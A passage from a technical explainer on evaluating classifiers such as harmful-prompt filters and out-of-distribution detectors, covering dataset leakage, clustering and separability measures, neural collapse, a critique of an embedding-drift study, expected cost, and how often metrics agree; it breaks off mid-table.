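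Duplicates, by contrast, make the left-out score too high. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies in the others, although Fomin describes the duplication as leakage that LODO eliminates. The results on left-out benign datasets are therefore probably somewhat too good, and the true gap somewhat larger, as Fomin also concludes. Deleting copies across datasets before training and leaving out related datasets together would prevent this inflation.

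The left-out datasets may also differ from the inputs a filter will receive. Public datasets often consist of single chat messages, and David and Fomin caution that their results may not extend to long conversations or records of software tools in use. Live traffic can be so different that, in the earlier tests on real users' prompts, detectors set to a 5% false positive rate often flagged far more. A LODO score can understate how well a filter will perform if the operator can add examples of its own traffic to the training data, and overstate it if attackers study the filter and adapt to it. The score is most useful for comparing classifiers and finding sources on which they fail. Estimating the error rate in deployment requires labelled samples from that deployment.

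## Clustering and separability of the classes

The measures described so far use a classifier's scores or decisions. Many classifiers, including the probes and prompt filters in earlier examples, work on embeddings, and their performance depends on where the embeddings of each class lie. Clustering and separability measures describe this arrangement directly. They need only labelled embeddings and a distance measure, so a developer can compare two embedding models before training any classifier.

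Most of these measures come from cluster analysis, where an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups and an analyst checks whether the groups are compact and far apart. This check can be misleading when labels define the groups, because a class can be easy to recognise without being compact or far from the others.

### Five measures on six points

Suppose that embeddings have only one dimension, with three benign prompts at 0, 1 and 5 and three harmful ones at 6, 7 and 8. The silhouette score compares two averages for each point. One, a, is its mean distance to the other points in its class, and the other, b, is its mean distance to the points in the nearest other class:

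silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the point is closer, on average, to another class than to its own.

| Prompt | Position | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.57 |
| Benign | 1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Benign | 5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | −0.56 |
| Harmful | 6 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.63 |
| Harmful | 7 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
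| Harmful | 8 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.75 |

The average is 0.46. The benign prompt at 5 lowers it considerably, although any threshold between 5 and 6 separates the classes perfectly and the AUROC is 1.

Four other measures use the average position of each class, called its centroid. Here the centroids are at 2 and 7. The formulas for the Davies-Bouldin and Calinski-Harabasz indices follow *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (Prasad and Chawla, 2026). Those for the Fisher ratio and centroid overlap follow *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

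| Measure | Calculation | Six points | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin index | For two classes, the sum of their average distances from their own centroids, divided by the distance between the centroids | (2 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.53 | Low |
| Calinski-Harabasz index | (B / (k − 1)) / (W / (n − k)) | 37.5 / 4 = 9.4 | High |
| Fisher discriminant ratio | (distance between centroids)² / (v₀ + v₁) | 25 / 5.33 = 4.7 | High |
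| Centroid overlap | Share of points closer to the other class's centroid | 1 / 6 = 17% | Low |

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of classes. W is the sum of the squared distances of all points from their class centroids. B is the sum of the squared distances of the class centroids from the overall mean, each multiplied by the size of its class. The variances of the two classes, v₀ and v₁, are averaged over the embedding dimensions. With more than two classes, the Davies-Bouldin index is the average of each class's worst value over the other classes.

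The Calinski-Harabasz index depends on the size of the dataset, so it can't be used to compare datasets of different sizes. Replacing each of the six points with ten copies would raise it from 9.4 to 136 without changing the Davies-Bouldin index, the Fisher ratio or the overlap.

### Easy to classify but poorly clustered

Suppose that benign prompts lie on a ring of radius 1 and harmful prompts on a concentric ring of radius 3. A classifier that uses the distance from the centre makes no errors. But both classes have the same centroid, so the Fisher ratio and the Calinski-Harabasz index are zero. The silhouette is only 0.20, because points on the outer ring are farther on average from each other (3.8) than from points on the inner ring (3.1). These low scores are still partly informative, because a simple probe limited to a straight boundary would also fail on this data.

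High-dimensional data can produce a low silhouette even when a linear boundary separates the classes well. Take two classes with normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every dimension, and with centroids 6 units apart along a single axis. Two points are typically √2,000, or 44.7, apart if they are from the same class and √2,036, or 45.1, apart if they are from different classes. The silhouette is therefore about 0.009, which looks like complete overlap, and the Davies-Bouldin index is also very poor, at about 10.5. Yet a classifier that uses only the axis separating the centroids has an AUROC above 0.9999, and the silhouette along that axis alone would be 0.80. The Fisher ratio is 36 / 2 = 18, which reflects this separability because the ratio divides by the average variance per dimension, not the total.

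*Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024) explains that, under certain conditions, the distances between all pairs of points become nearly equal as dimensions are added, which makes the silhouette, Davies-Bouldin and Calinski-Harabasz measures unreliable. However, in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, Powell (2022) tested 24 clustering measures on simulated data with between 5 and 350 dimensions. For well-separated, normally distributed clusters, all but one kept or improved their ability to identify the correct number of clusters.

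The two results are compatible because extra dimensions can add either noise or information. In the example above, 999 of the 1,000 dimensions are noise. In Powell's main simulations, the distance between clusters grows along with the spread within them. If the centroids of two classes were 1 unit apart along every axis, the silhouette would be roughly 0.18 in both 10 and 1,000 dimensions, while the best possible AUROC would rise from 0.987 to almost exactly 1. Powell's task was also different, since choosing the number of clusters within one dataset doesn't require a measure's values to be comparable across embeddings.

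Small samples cause the opposite problem for the Fisher ratio. If 200 points from a single distribution in 1,000 dimensions are split at random into two classes of 100, the centroids will be about 4.5 units apart by chance, and the Fisher ratio will be about 10. A developer should therefore compare the ratio with its value after shuffling the labels.

### Well clustered but hard to classify

The silhouette can also be high when much of a rare class can't be separated from the other class. Suppose that 950 benign prompts form a tight cluster. Of 50 harmful prompts, 25 form their own tight cluster far away, and the other 25 lie among the benign ones and are indistinguishable from them. If the average distance is 1 within a cluster and 10 between the two clusters, the silhouette is 0.77. But no classifier of these embeddings could have an expected AUROC above 0.75, and at a low false positive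 rate even the best one would miss about half of the harmful prompts.

*Composite Silhouette* (2026) lists imbalance in cluster size among the main weaknesses of the silhouette. Averaging within each class first shows this weakness, giving a silhouette of 0.82 for the benign prompts and −0.19 for the harmful ones.

### DCSI

Gauss, Scheipl and Herrmann (2025), in *DCSI*, propose a measure that does not favour round classes. DCSI stands for density cluster separability index. For two classes, the calculation has four steps:

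1. Keep only each class's core points, which have at least a set number of neighbours from the same class within a set distance. This reduces the influence of outliers.
2. Find the separation, the smallest distance between core points of different classes.
3. Join the core points of each class into a tree with the smallest possible total length. The longest link in either tree is the connectedness, and a short one means that neither class has large gaps.
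4. Divide separation by connectedness to get q, and calculate DCSI = q / (1 + q).

DCSI runs from 0 to 1. For the two rings with 60 evenly spaced points each, the separation is 2 and the longest link is 0.31, so their ratio q is 6.4 and DCSI is 0.86.

Gauss and colleagues compared DCSI with other measures on simulated data. In the table, the silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so random labels give a silhouette of 0.50. N3 measures how often a point's nearest neighbour has the same label.

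| Data | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz | N3 | DCSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two round classes, far apart | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Two interlocking crescents | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Two nested circles | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| One cloud divided by a straight line | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Random labels | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

DCSI handles the crescents and circles well. It gives the divided cloud a low score, even though a straight line separates the two classes, because Gauss and colleagues want to measure whether labels match natural clusters, and the labels of touching classes do not. N3 is the better guide to classification in this case. DCSI was designed to track the success of DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds clusters by density, and over 6,298 simulated datasets it correlated with that success more strongly than any other measure tested.

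DCSI also loses its meaning in high dimensions. As distances become nearly equal, separation and connectedness do too, and DCSI approaches 0.5 whether or not the classes are separable. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, DCSI was 0.60, compared with 0.93 after an algorithm had compressed the images to three dimensions. Gauss and colleagues acknowledge that DCSI is very similar to two earlier indices, which they learned of only during peer review.

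### The choice of distance

These measures all depend on a distance that a classifier may not use. In the 1,000-dimensional example, multiplying all values on the useful axis by 10 would raise the silhouette from 0.009 to about 0.37. A linear classifier could divide its weight on that axis by 10 and make exactly the same decisions as before.

Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, is a common alternative to Euclidean distance. For embeddings of length 1, it equals half the squared Euclidean distance. The two therefore order all pairs of points identically, but they can give different silhouettes. In the 1,000-dimensional example, using squared distances would double the silhouette to 0.018.

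Prasad and Chawla's February 2026 malware study shows how far a classifier's accuracy and the geometry of its embedding can diverge. They trained a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to assign malicious programs to the 200 most common malware families. The neural network's embedding was the output of a 128-unit layer. XGBoost's embedding listed the number of the leaf, or end point, that a program reached in each of 100 trees.

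| | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 80.2% |
| Silhouette | −0.47 | 0.33 |
| Davies-Bouldin index (lower is better) | 22.2 | 2.0 |
| Calinski-Harabasz index | 348 | 990 |

XGBoost is ten points more accurate but much worse on all three measures of geometry, partly because of the Euclidean distance. Leaf numbers are arbitrary, so two programs in leaves 7 and 8 need not be similar, but Euclidean distance treats them as close. XGBoost never uses this distance, since it adds up a learned value for each leaf.

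A fairer distance between two programs is the share of trees that put them in different leaves. Prasad and Chawla used this distance in the simpler task of separating malicious from benign programs. For each program, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had the same label. The average was 71.7 for XGBoost with the leaf-based distance and 94.5 for the neural network with Euclidean distance, so the choice of distance does not explain the whole difference between the two models. They did not repeat this test for the 200 families, where the silhouette was negative.

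When XGBoost also received the malware family as an input, its average rose to 98.0. This is a shortcut, because only malicious programs have a family. The neural network's embedding is better for finding programs similar to a new one, while XGBoost is better at naming the family.

### When geometry tracks accuracy

Adaloglou, Senft and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K*, found that three measures of how classes cluster each explained more than 98% of the variation in a linear classifier's accuracy (R² > 0.98) across several sets of image classes, most with 1,000 classes each. The measures were the silhouette, the Davies-Bouldin index and how close images of the same class lie to each other. They used one fixed network to embed the images, then computed the measures and trained the classifier on the embeddings.

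The high R² is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sets fall into two groups. Accuracy was 78% on randomly chosen classes and 82% on the ImageNet classes, compared with 95% to 96% on sets that Adaloglou and colleagues built from easily recognised classes. A line through two tight groups almost always fits well, so the R² mainly shows that the measures can distinguish easy sets from ordinary ones, not that they could rank two sets of similar difficulty.

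The study also compared different classes within one embedding. The malware study compared different embeddings of the same classes, as developers do when they choose an embedding model. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, warn against using the silhouette for this purpose in biology, where researchers merge measurements of individual cells from several laboratories into one embedding. The silhouette was designed to choose the number of clusters within a single embedding. When it is used to compare embeddings, it gives higher scores to those with compact, round groups of cells, although roundness has no biological meaning.

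They also describe a problem that affects any dataset with more than two classes. Since the silhouette compares a point's own class only with the nearest other class, a point can have a silhouette near 0 because its class overlaps with one other class, even if it is far from all the rest. In biology, researchers treat values near 0 as a sign that data from different laboratories have mixed well. On a collection of breast cells, the usual silhouette-based score for mixing rated the worst of three embeddings highest and the best lowest.

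For prompts, the choice of labels matters as much as the choice of distance. Embeddings often encode which dataset a prompt comes from, so a high silhouette score for harmful and benign prompts may reflect differences between their source datasets. Calculating the score separately within each dataset that contains both classes avoids this problem.

### Neural collapse and unfamiliar inputs

Training itself can make classes more compact. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes neural collapse, a pattern in the last layers of many image classifiers, by four properties. The embeddings of each class move closer to their centroid. The centroids move to equal distances from each other, as far apart as possible. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's centroid. As a result, the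 classifier picks the class with the nearest centroid. If the collapse were complete, *a* would be 0 for every point and the silhouette would be 1.

Compact classes leave more empty space between them, where a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs. But an embedding that keeps only the features that distinguish the training classes may discard features a later classifier needs to recognise new ones. Harun and colleagues tested both effects with two-part networks. They trained the main part, the encoder, to keep its embeddings spread out, and followed it with a projector whose fixed weights encourage collapse. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and averaged the results over eight other datasets.

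| Network and part | Spread within classes (NC1) | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ViT-T, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| ViT-T, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |

NC1 measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. The last column gives the error of a small classifier trained on the embeddings to recognise the new classes. In all three networks, the more compact embedding was better for detecting unfamiliar classes and worse for learning to recognise them. The experiment did not test familiar classes in an altered style, so it doesn't show whether compactness helps or hurts robustness.

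However, compactness alone does not determine how well detection works. An ordinary VGG17 had far more compact classes (NC1 of 0.77) than the encoder in the table, but a worse FPR95 of 94.9%. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower NC1 (0.38) but an FPR95 of 87.4%. Krumpl and colleagues also found that some training recipes compress the embeddings so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Compact familiar classes help only if unfamiliar inputs fall outside them, and none of the measures here can establish that from familiar data.

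Geometry might still help in choosing a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a comparison first published in November 2025, tested 22 confidence scores on image classifiers trained in several ways. The best type of score depended on both the network and the task:

| Task | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
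|---|---|---|
| Finding the classifier's errors | Scores from class probabilities | Scores from class probabilities |
| Near-OOD images | Scores from the classifier's raw outputs | No single type |
| More distant images | Distances to class centroids or decision boundaries | Mainly how poorly a few main directions reconstruct the embedding |

The VGG-13 networks were close to neural collapse and the transformers were not, which may explain the difference. To test this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier described each network by eight measures of collapse and compared all pairs of networks. Pairs with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the type of training. The link remained after they controlled for accuracy on familiar data.

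They then trained a model on the VGG-13 results to predict from geometry alone which scores would do well, and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18 network. The table shows the gap in AUGRC between the best score on each shortlist and the best of all 22.

| Average gap (lower is better) | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score, used for every network | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
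| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist predicted from geometry | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasise the reduction of 55% to 80% compared with the single score. The random shortlists show that more than half of that reduction comes from having eight chances instead of one. The rest comes from geometry, but an operator would still have to choose one score from the shortlist without knowing which was best. The method also worked only between similar networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

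Scaling all embeddings to the same length before calculating Mahalanobis distance improved detection in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of those with transformers. On ImageNet, the scaled distance was the best detection score in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the unscaled distance.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often appears on training data but not on test data. Separability measured on training embeddings can therefore greatly overstate how separable the classes are on new inputs, even inputs of the same kind as the training data.

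### Checking a claim about embedding drift

A classifier built on a language model's embeddings may stop working when the developer updates the model. Sahoo and colleagues studied this risk in March 2026 with 10,000 comments from news websites, half of them toxic. They trained logistic regression classifiers on embeddings from two models and measured how separable the two classes were in the training embeddings.

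| | Qwen-0.6B, base | Qwen-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.245 | 0.198 |
| Fisher ratio | 4.23 | 3.12 |
| Centroid overlap | 12.3% | 18.7% |

Two of the paper's conclusions do not follow from the evidence. The first is that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from safe ones. The second is that a tiny change to the embeddings reduces the classifier's AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50.

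The two models differ in size (0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters) as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Their embeddings also differ in dimension (896 and 1,024), which affects the Fisher ratio. A fair test would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

Lower separability may not have made the classifier worse. At the largest change, AUROC fell by 39.2% for the base model and 41.2% for the model with lower separability. If both ended at 0.50, the base model started at about 0.82 and the other at about 0.85.

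The silhouettes are also hard to reconcile with the Fisher ratios. By the paper's formula, a Fisher ratio of 4.23 in 896 dimensions means the average squared distance between the classes is only about 0.5% larger than the average within them. If the two classes had similar shapes and spreads, the silhouette would be about 0.002, not 0.245. Either the classes have very different spreads or the two measures come from differently processed embeddings.

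Sahoo and colleagues simulated an update by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every dimension of the embeddings, adding the same vector of length σ to every embedding, or rotating all the embeddings. They then rescaled the embeddings to length 1. They describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, which is right for the shared vector but not for the noise. Across 896 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, and is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°. The table gives the approximate angle for each kind of change.

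| σ | Random noise | Fixed vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

Random noise with a σ of about 0.0006 would cause a turn of 1°. The reported collapse under noise therefore resulted from a large change, and it may be weak evidence about the effects of small ones.

The result for the fixed vector is harder to explain. Logistic regression ranks inputs by w · z + b, where z is the embedding, w the weights and b a constant. Adding σv to every embedding gives

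w · (z + σv) + b = (w · z + b) + σ(w · v)

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Rescaling to length 1 alters this only slightly, because even at σ = 0.15 the lengths typically vary by about 0.5%. A fixed vector could easily ruin accuracy by pushing every score over the threshold, but it should barely change the AUROC. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report AUROCs between roughly 0.46 and 0.52 for all three kinds of change at the largest σ. A coding error could cause this, as could calculating AUROC from the decisions instead of the scores, since a classifier that flags everything then gets exactly 0.5.

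The paper's theoretical explanation does not predict a collapse either. The paper estimates that at σ = 0.02, a typical input's squared score is 2.79 times the noise variance, and states that classification falls to chance when this ratio is below about 3. But noise of that size would push a typical score across the threshold only about 5% of the time. The true effect could be larger, because the classifier divides each dimension by its standard deviation, which can magnify the noise.

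Sahoo and colleagues caution that their simulated changes may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real changes as unknown. Their advice to retest and retrain a classifier after every update is still sensible, because a new model may arrange its embeddings quite differently. One could measure the risk by embedding the same labelled comments with a model before and after a real update and applying the old classifier to both sets of embeddings.

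## Whether one number can be enough

Every measure described so far can miss a fault that another reveals. Many researchers conclude that a single score is not enough. The argument has three premises:

1. Any score fixes a dataset, a threshold or range of thresholds, and a weighting of errors.
2. Two classifiers that tie on one such choice can differ on another.
3. Operators differ in the prevalence they face and in what each kind of error costs them.

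Therefore no single score can serve every use.

The first premise holds by construction, since nobody can compute a score without making these choices, even if only by default. For the second, Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives an example with 500 positives and 500 negatives. Three systems each make 250 errors:

| Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
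|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The three systems have the same accuracy, but F1 is highest for the one with no misses, and MCC is lowest for the balanced one. Changing the data or the task can also change the ranking. Earlier sections described OOD detectors whose ranking changed with a new random seed, and methods that were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but bad at detecting errors.

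The third premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also requires that the operators' circumstances differ enough to reverse their preference between two classifiers. Expected cost calculations show that they can differ that much.

### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average cost of a classifier's errors. For a harm filter:

expected cost = c_miss × π × (1 − recall) + c_FA × (1 − π) × FPR

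Here c_miss is the cost of missing a harmful prompt, c_FA is the cost of blocking a benign one, and π is the prevalence of harmful prompts expected in use, which may differ from the prevalence in the test set.

The hypothetical filter has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall to 0.60 and the false positive rate to 0.005. The table shows the total penalty per 10,000 prompts when 1% are harmful and each false alarm has a penalty of 1.

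| | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 10 | 495 | 595 | 1,495 |
| Stricter threshold | 40 | About 50 | 450 | 4,050 |
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The stricter threshold is better for an operator whose misses cost 10 each and worse for one whose misses cost 100, with the preference reversing at about 15. Any score that ranks one threshold above the other therefore gives one of these operators the wrong ranking, and a score that ties the thresholds doesn't help either operator choose.

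The example also shows that the conclusion is limited, because each operator can choose correctly using a single number, the expected cost at their own prevalence and cost ratio. Ferrer recommends expected cost for most, if not all, classification decisions, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all of them, in place of F-beta and MCC.

Ferrer also divides the expected cost by that of the better constant rule, here either allowing everything or blocking everything. A result above 1 means the operator would do better without the classifier. At a miss cost of 10, the current threshold has a normalised cost of 0.60 and the stricter one 0.45. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the current threshold's normalised cost is 5.05, so using the filter costs about five times as much as the better constant rule.

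A filter can have a much higher F1 than allowing everything without making fewer errors. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 100 harmful prompts and blocks 90 of 900 benign ones. It makes 100 errors, as many as allowing everything, so its normalised cost is 1 when both kinds of error are weighted equally. But its F1 is 0.64, compared with 0.18 for blocking everything and 0 for allowing everything.

The objection from expected cost is therefore sound when its conditions are met, but they are hard to meet. The first is that the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error must be known. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that accuracy assumes equal costs, which would treat wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release. They used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024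 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health.

An operator who knows only a range of cost ratios can still compare classifiers with one number. If scores are calibrated, expected cost is lowest when the operator flags inputs whose probability of being positive exceeds c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss), so the best threshold depends on the cost ratio. The Brier score is proportional to the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1, including many that no operator would choose. Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over a plausible interval. If a miss costs between 10 and 100 times as much as a false alarm, that interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. This version ranks classifiers as the ordinary Brier score would if every score below 0.01 were raised to 0.01 and every score above 0.09 were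 lowered to 0.09.

Another condition is that the operator can decide about each input separately. If a team can review only 200 prompts a day, flagging one more means dropping another, so the share of harmful prompts among the top 200 is a more useful figure.

The condition most likely to fail is that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in use. In the earlier study of jailbreak detectors, thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate often flagged more than 20% of real users' benign prompts. At a 20% false positive rate, the invented filter would have an expected cost of 2,080 per 10,000 prompts when a miss costs 10, about twice the expected cost of having no filter. Expected cost can summarise the measurements needed for a decision, but it can't replace them.

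### Choosing one model from many

A team that has trained fifty classifiers but can deploy only one needs a way to rank them. Ng (2018) argues for a single-number metric on these grounds in *Machine Learning Yearning*. In Ng's example, one classifier has 95% precision and 90% recall, and the other has 98% precision and 85% recall. Neither is clearly better, and a team that tests dozens of ideas can't stop to debate each such pair. The first classifier ranks higher by F1, with 92.4% against 91.0%.

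However, F1 ranks the two classifiers using a built-in trade-off between misses and false alarms. For every 100 positives, the second classifier has five more misses and about three fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice if a false alarm is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a miss.

In his next chapter, Ng offers a better method, optimising one metric and setting a minimum standard for each of the others. A team building a device that wakes when someone speaks its name could minimise missed wake words while allowing at most one false alarm in 24 hours. Google's guidance for developers similarly advises agreeing on one metric for comparing models and setting separate goals that any acceptable model must meet.

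This procedure ranks the acceptable models in a single order, so having to choose one model doesn't mean that one measurement is enough. The minimum standards also catch faults that the main metric doesn't measure. Ng describes a cat-picture classifier that is the more accurate of two but is unacceptable because it occasionally lets pornographic images through. In such a case, Ng advises changing the metric rather than continuing to choose by hand.

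### How often measures agree

One measure would be enough in practice if different measures nearly always ranked classifiers the same way, even if they can disagree in principle. Evidence on whether they do is fairly recent. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) found only a few studies of how well different scores' rankings agree, and none that used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of classifiers that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

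In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, a study of anomaly detection in time series, Lyu (2026) ranked six detectors by twelve measures on each of 250 series. The mean tau between measures was 0.684, so two measures typically put about 13 of the 15 pairs of detectors in the same order. However, the top detector varied with the choice of measure in 84% of series for the eleven newer measures, and in 63% for the smaller group that Lyu recommends.

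With only six detectors, these figures are coarse, as Lyu acknowledges. Comparing many measures also makes it more likely that at least one will rank a different detector first. But the study also does not establish that the measures generally agree. Tau averaged below 0.6 on 24% of series, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 30%. Lyu had set 25% as the threshold for saying that the choice of measure reorders detectors, and the interval extends to both sides of it.

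*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, November 2026), a larger comparison of 23 models on 48 two-class biomedical datasets, shows a similar pattern. The table compares the models' ranking by AUROC with their rankings by other measures.

| Measure | Median tau with AUROC | Datasets where the top model changes |
|---|---|---|
| AUPR | 0.80 | 19 of 48 |
| Brier score | 0.52 | 26 of 48 |
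| Log loss | 0.45 | 28 of 48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.08 | 44 of 48 |

Log loss, like the Brier score, assesses the probabilities themselves, but penalises confident mistakes more heavily. With AUPR, the top model changed on 12 of the 23 datasets where one class was more than twice as common as the other, and on 7 of the 25 more balanced ones.

In the last row, the model with the best average rank for calibration error came close to last by AUROC. This is the least surprising result, given the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated but uninformative classifier. The changes between AUROC and AUPR may also matter less than one would expect, even though there are many of them. The ten leading models did not differ significantly across the whole benchmark of 94 datasets, so many changes at the top are probably between models that perform about equally well, and choosing by the less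 suitable measure would often make little difference.

The difference can be larger in OOD detection. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives average ranks for 16 scoring methods over eight tasks. The same method ranks first by AUROC and FPR95, and most others fall in roughly the same order, but RMDS, a variant of Mahalanobis distance, is tenth by AUROC and fourth by FPR95. In reinforcement learning, *OOD-RL-Bench* found that the same few detectors did best on simple anomalies by AUROC, FPR95 and detection delay. On other anomalies, the choice of detector depended on which of the three metrics mattered most to the operator.

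In a smaller experiment with five classifiers on one dataset, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) found that no two of four measures ranked the classifiers in the same order. This is weak evidence that the measures differ in ways that matter in practice, because swapping two similar classifiers is enough to change a ranking.

One good measure can usually separate strong classifiers from weak ones, but it is less reliable for choosing among the strongest, which is often what an operator has to do.

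### Picking the flattering measure

A more troubling objection is that reporting many measures makes it easier to mislead. With ten measures to choose from, most developers can find one on which their classifier outperforms the others.

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much the ranking of methods depends on such choices. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, using nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of combining results across datasets. Eight methods ranked first under at least one of the 288 possible combinations, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third.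 The choices of performance measure and datasets had the largest effects.

This is a strong reason not to choose the measure after seeing the results, but a weak reason to publish only one number. A developer who tries ten measures and reports only the best has also chosen after seeing the results, and the reader can't tell. It is better to fix the main measure, its minimum conditions and the test datasets in advance, then report everything in the plan whatever the outcome. Nießl and colleagues note that readers of a benchmark study cannot check when its designers made their choices, so the evaluator should also publish the plan before running the tests.

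A related mistake is to count similar measures as separate evidence. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting on information retrieval, lists this as a common flaw, along with selecting metrics after the fact. If AUROC and AUPR rank methods in nearly the same order, a win on both is little more evidence than a win on one.

Even with the measure fixed, a developer can also get a flattering number by running a detector many times and reporting the best result. Lyu tested scores that contained no information about where the anomalies were. A single attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of series, but the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. For AUPR, the figures were 2% and 8%. When a series has only one short anomaly, the AUROC of random scores varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can be high. Their AUPR stays close to the prevalence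 of anomalies, which was typically 0.34%. An AUROC therefore means little if the developer does not say how many runs it was chosen from.

### Two filters, six measures

A hypothetical comparison shows how several measures can work together. Filters X and Y both apply logistic regression to embeddings, but the embeddings come from different language models. The developer sets each filter's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 1,000 benign prompts, then tests both filters on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 other benign prompts held out at random from the training pool.

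| Measure | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 29% | 58% |
| Realised FPR on real users' messages | 14% | 6% |
| Average AUROC on left-out datasets | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Silhouette of the embeddings | 0.31 | 0.06 |

X wins on F1, AUROC and silhouette, and Y wins on the rest. Counting wins would be pointless, because the measures answer different questions.

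X has a higher AUROC than Y, so it ranks this test set better. Y's lower F1 alone could have been due to a badly placed threshold. The order reverses at a 1% false positive rate because X's harmful scores are bunched together, like those in an earlier example. On a scale where benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, X's harmful scores have a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while Y's have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

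With 1,000 calibration prompts, chance alone would usually put the realised false positive rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. Y's 6% is within that range and X's 14% is far outside it, so X evidently gives higher scores to real users' messages than to the benign prompts in the pool. X's AUROC also falls sharply on left-out datasets, which is consistent with the same fault. X may have learned to recognise the datasets, a problem described in the earlier section on left-out data.

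The developer should then recalculate the silhouette within each dataset that contains both classes. If it falls to 0.02 for X and stays at about 0.05 for Y, X's compact groups corresponded mostly to data sources rather than classes. Y's low silhouette is no reason for concern, as the earlier 1,000-dimensional example showed.

The developer can now reset the thresholds on real messages. If X's benign scores have risen without spreading out and its harmful scores haven't changed, restoring a 5% false positive rate lowers X's recall from 87% to 39%. Y's recall falls only from 77% to 75%. The next table gives normalised expected costs at 1% prevalence, with a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

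| | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set, 5% FPR | 0.62 | 0.73 |
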